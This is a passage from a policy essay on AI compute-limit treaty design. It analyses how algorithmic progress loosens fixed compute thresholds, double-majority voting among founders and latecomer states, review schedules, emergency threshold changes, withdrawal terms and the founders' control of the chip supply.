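| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

Each figure is the computation needed to match a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train in the first year. Training below 10²² operations is free from oversight, so at the sixfold rate a developer could match that model within three years without asking permission. At the threefold rate, this would take a little over four years.

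The limit on unmonitored chips becomes outdated in the same way. The draft lets anyone own up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual improvement, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days.

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. The draft bans research into more efficient training partly to prevent such jumps, so the threshold would become outdated more slowly if the ban worked. But Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may be impossible to stop. Finke also expects better algorithms and data to keep improving AI under a cap on computation.

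An agreement that kept its compute threshold fixed would therefore become looser every year without anyone voting for it. In most treaties, blocking a change preserves the existing rule. Here, a state that wanted weaker limits could get them by blocking every attempt to lower the threshold, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models with the same compute. A high voting requirement for amendments would make such blocking easier.

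One remedy would be to make the limit fall automatically, say to a third of its previous level each year, unless the members voted otherwise. States that wanted looser limits would then have to win a vote instead of blocking one. But the founders would have to guess the rate in advance. If the research ban worked well, automatic cuts would soon outlaw harmless training, including in countries that had just begun to build an AI industry, so the members would need a reliable way to pause the cuts.

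### Coming in while the text is still open

The cheapest time to give latecomers influence is before they are latecomers, while there is no finished bargain to reopen.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their agreement that begins with exchanges between the United States and China. The two countries would then report their large AI systems to each other. Their arrangements would serve as templates for other states, which could join "using standardized reporting formats". Those formats would determine what every later member had to count, disclose and open to inspection. A government that wanted to influence them would have to get involved at the second stage, years before there was a treaty to join.

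The founders could invite perhaps ten likely entrants to send experts to the drafting sessions and propose text, but without a veto. The choice of states would be contentious. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the restricted forums on AI choose their members by economic status or region, and either test would leave out many future members. A mix of criteria might work better, with some seats for countries that make chips or host large data centres and at least one for each region.

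Extra participants would slow the talks and make leaks more likely, a serious drawback when the subject is the location of military computers. The founders could keep sessions on that subject closed and open the rest. Invited states might also waste the opportunity, as most of the Basel Committee's newcomers did, so the offer should include money for experts and preparation.

### Thirty members and one vote

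Suppose an agreement has 6 founders and 24 later entrants, and changing a threshold takes two thirds of the votes. If all 30 members vote, a change needs 20 votes. The entrants could pass one without any founder's support, but the founders would need at least 14 entrants to vote with them.

A further rule could require a change to win a majority in each group, meaning at least 4 founders and 13 entrants. Those 17 votes would not be enough, because the change would still need 20 in total.

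| Founders in favour | Entrants needed under a two-thirds rule | Entrants needed with a majority in each group as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Cannot pass |
| 3 | 17 | Cannot pass |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 |

Neither group can now act alone, but at this size the extra rule protects only the founders. The entrants were already safe, because all six founders together needed the votes of 14 entrants, which is more than half. Requiring a majority of entrants matters earlier, when there are few of them. With only 6 entrants, two thirds would be 8 votes, and the founders could pass a change with the support of just 2 entrants. If a majority of each group were required, they would need 4. Both groups therefore have a good reason to accept a double majority at the start, since it protects entrants at first and founders later.

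The drawback of the double majority is that it makes changes easier to block. Stopping a change takes 11 members under the plain rule, but under the double majority 3 founders, a tenth of the membership, can do it, while the entrants still need 11. Because a compute threshold gets looser if it is left unchanged, those 3 founders could weaken the limits by voting against every cut.

The rule also fails to protect the two most important founders. If the United States and China were among the six, the other four could join 16 entrants and impose a change that both opposed. Neither government would be likely to sign on those terms.

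It would probably be better to group states by what they do, as the ozone treaty roughly does, than by when they joined. One group could be the states that host frontier developers, and the other could be everyone else. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority of it would mean both of them, so each would keep its veto. But the two would also need 18 of the other 28 members to reach 20 votes. They could still block changes they could not accept, but they would lose the power the November draft gives them to change limits for everyone else by themselves. A state that began to host a frontier developer would join the first group and dilute both vetoes, so the founders would need to settle in advance how a state qualifies.

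### Tightening, loosening and review

The parties could also make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen it. In the thirty-member agreement, tightening might need only a majority in each group, which could take as few as 17 votes, while loosening would need both those majorities and at least 20 votes in total. This suits a safety treaty because a limit that is too loose could allow irreversible harm, while one that is too strict mainly delays benefits.

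Latecomers have reason to distrust this mechanism. A strict limit burdens a country whose companies hope to build powerful models more than one whose companies already own them. Any mistake would also be hard to correct, as the ten-state example showed. The agreement could reduce both problems by letting the limit rise or fall by no more than a factor of ten a year. That would keep pace with even a sixfold annual improvement, but it would stop members from cutting the limit to almost nothing in a single vote, as the whaling commission did with catches.

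Scheduled reviews would give latecomers a regular chance to raise objections, provided the conference can make decisions. Both MIRI drafts provide for a review every three years, while *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides for one at least every year. Three years is too long to wait to review thresholds, since the computation needed for a given ability could fall to one twenty-seventh of its starting level in that time. That interval better suits issues that change more slowly, such as how the inspection system treats trade secrets or whether latecomers are getting the access they were promised.

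Each review could cover a list of annexes fixed in advance, but not the agreement's purpose or voting rules. Finke warns, however, that a fixed deadline could become a focus for lobbying, and that developers who expect limits to expire could use the remaining time to prepare for rapid expansion. If existing limits stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, a failed review would at least not lead to a period without limits.

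### Answers, qualifications and money

There are ways to give latecomers influence without changing the voting rules. The simplest is to require written answers to objections. The November draft already has a similar requirement for suspected violations. When one party raises a concern about another, the accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council has no comparable duty when a party recommends an amendment. The agreement could require it to accept the proposal or publish its reasons for refusing within 90 days.

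Requiring a council to publish its reasons for rejecting proposals would demand very little of the founders, so it would give latecomers little power. The council could still reject every proposal with a brief, polite reply, or claim that its reasons are secret. But published reasons would show other governments what they needed to change to win support, and could help them form a coalition before the next review.

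Latecomers could also earn votes by meeting set criteria, as countries do in Antarctica through scientific research. If a country earned a vote by owning large data centres, governments would have a reason to build what the agreement was trying to limit. Better criteria would be a good inspection record for two years and a working institute for testing AI systems, which several poorer countries could run together. Certification of the kind Trager and colleagues proposed could provide evidence that a country meets these criteria.

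An independent auditor should decide whether a country qualifies for a vote, because existing members might otherwise refuse it over an unrelated quarrel. The founders would lose control over who else gets a vote, and some would no doubt object. But a country that met every condition and still had no vote would have good reason to distrust the rest of the agreement.

Control of money and staff may matter more than any of this. Under the November draft, the council appoints the head of the technical body and sets the budget, while the technical staff would write most of the proposals. A latecomer with a vote but nobody on the staff would mostly vote on other countries' ideas. The parties could require the head and deputy to come from different groups and reserve some technical posts for later entrants. They could also let a committee with equal numbers from each group run a fund for testing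 and training, as the ozone treaty does with its own fund.

Founders will worry about spies, since the technical body would know where every large cluster of chips was. Separating sensitive inspection work from standard-setting would help, although the people who write the standards need to know what inspectors find. Donors may also give less if they do not control how the money is spent. The earlier MIRI draft spreads the cost over all parties and allows voluntary contributions for capacity-building, which would make it harder for two countries to treat the organisation as theirs.

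### Would the scheme survive a crisis?

The first worry is delay. If researchers discovered a training method that needed a tenth of the usual computation, and the limit had to fall within days, thirty governments could not agree in time. Both MIRI drafts handle this well by letting the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. The members could then vote on whether to keep the change. The present wording does not limit the clause to tightening, but it should, and the head should not be able to renew the same measure without a vote. Thirty days is still a short time to assemble 20 votes, so a smaller elected council might need the power to extend the measure once.

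Rich countries might also buy votes with aid, cheap chips or access to models. Both sides in the whaling dispute recruited members, and many governments that might join an AI agreement already depend on American or Chinese technology. A double majority makes it harder to buy a change, because the buyer would need support in both groups. But it can make obstruction cheaper, since a founder would need only two other founders to block a proposal. A waiting period before new members can vote would discourage last-minute recruitment. Secret ballots would make it harder for a buyer to check how a country voted, though they would also hide a government's vote from its own citizens. None of these measures would end a country's dependence on a patron, so they only partly answer the objection.

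Founders might leave if they lost an important vote. But they should have little to fear, because the purpose would be fixed, the movable limits could change only gradually, and nothing could pass without a majority of the founders. The agreement could also let them withdraw on workable terms. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and expects states to be tempted to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice and the surrender of chips, which would protect the remaining members much more if the leaver complied.

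Latecomers have no good response if the United States or China is determined to withdraw, because no group of them could make either country surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as installing switches that would let the two countries disable each other's clusters, or moving important computers to third countries that could seize them if the owner withdrew. The second option would give some latecomers unusual power over a founder, which is probably why a founder would refuse it.

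Members will also disagree about which rules are fixed. The November draft lists remote deactivation of chips as a possible monitoring method. The technical body could add it as a routine update, yet it would let the council switch off a member's data centres, so members could dispute whether it is a new method or a new power. The distinction hardly matters while the same two countries decide both kinds of change, but it would matter a great deal if latecomers could vote on only one kind.

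A good partial solution is to list every item that can be changed without a full amendment, along with its limits, treat everything else as fixed, and let independent arbitrators settle doubtful cases quickly. But even a complete list will go out of date. Scher and colleagues see early signs that developers can improve models by using more computation when people use them instead of during training. If so, an agreement whose list covered only training would need a full amendment to deal with the most important new risk. The founders could list computation during use from the start, but they cannot list methods that nobody has thought of.

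The hardest objection to answer is that the founders would control the chips however members voted. The November draft usefully presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members. But it allows transfers of chipmaking equipment only if the council agrees by consensus, so the founders could keep latecomers permanently dependent on their supplies. A latecomer that voted against the United States might also have its next order of processors delayed with no written explanation.

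The agreement could turn the presumption into a right, require reasons for any refusal and send disputes to arbitrators. It could also spread the equipment among several members or hold a reserve of computing power under joint control. Countries that make essential parts of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, could retaliate if the founders broke their promises, so the rules would probably work for them. Kenya would have the same rights but nothing comparable to withhold. If an American or Chinese government ignored the arbitrators, Kenya could complain publicly and look for chips in the other country, but its vote and its legal right would not get the processors delivered.
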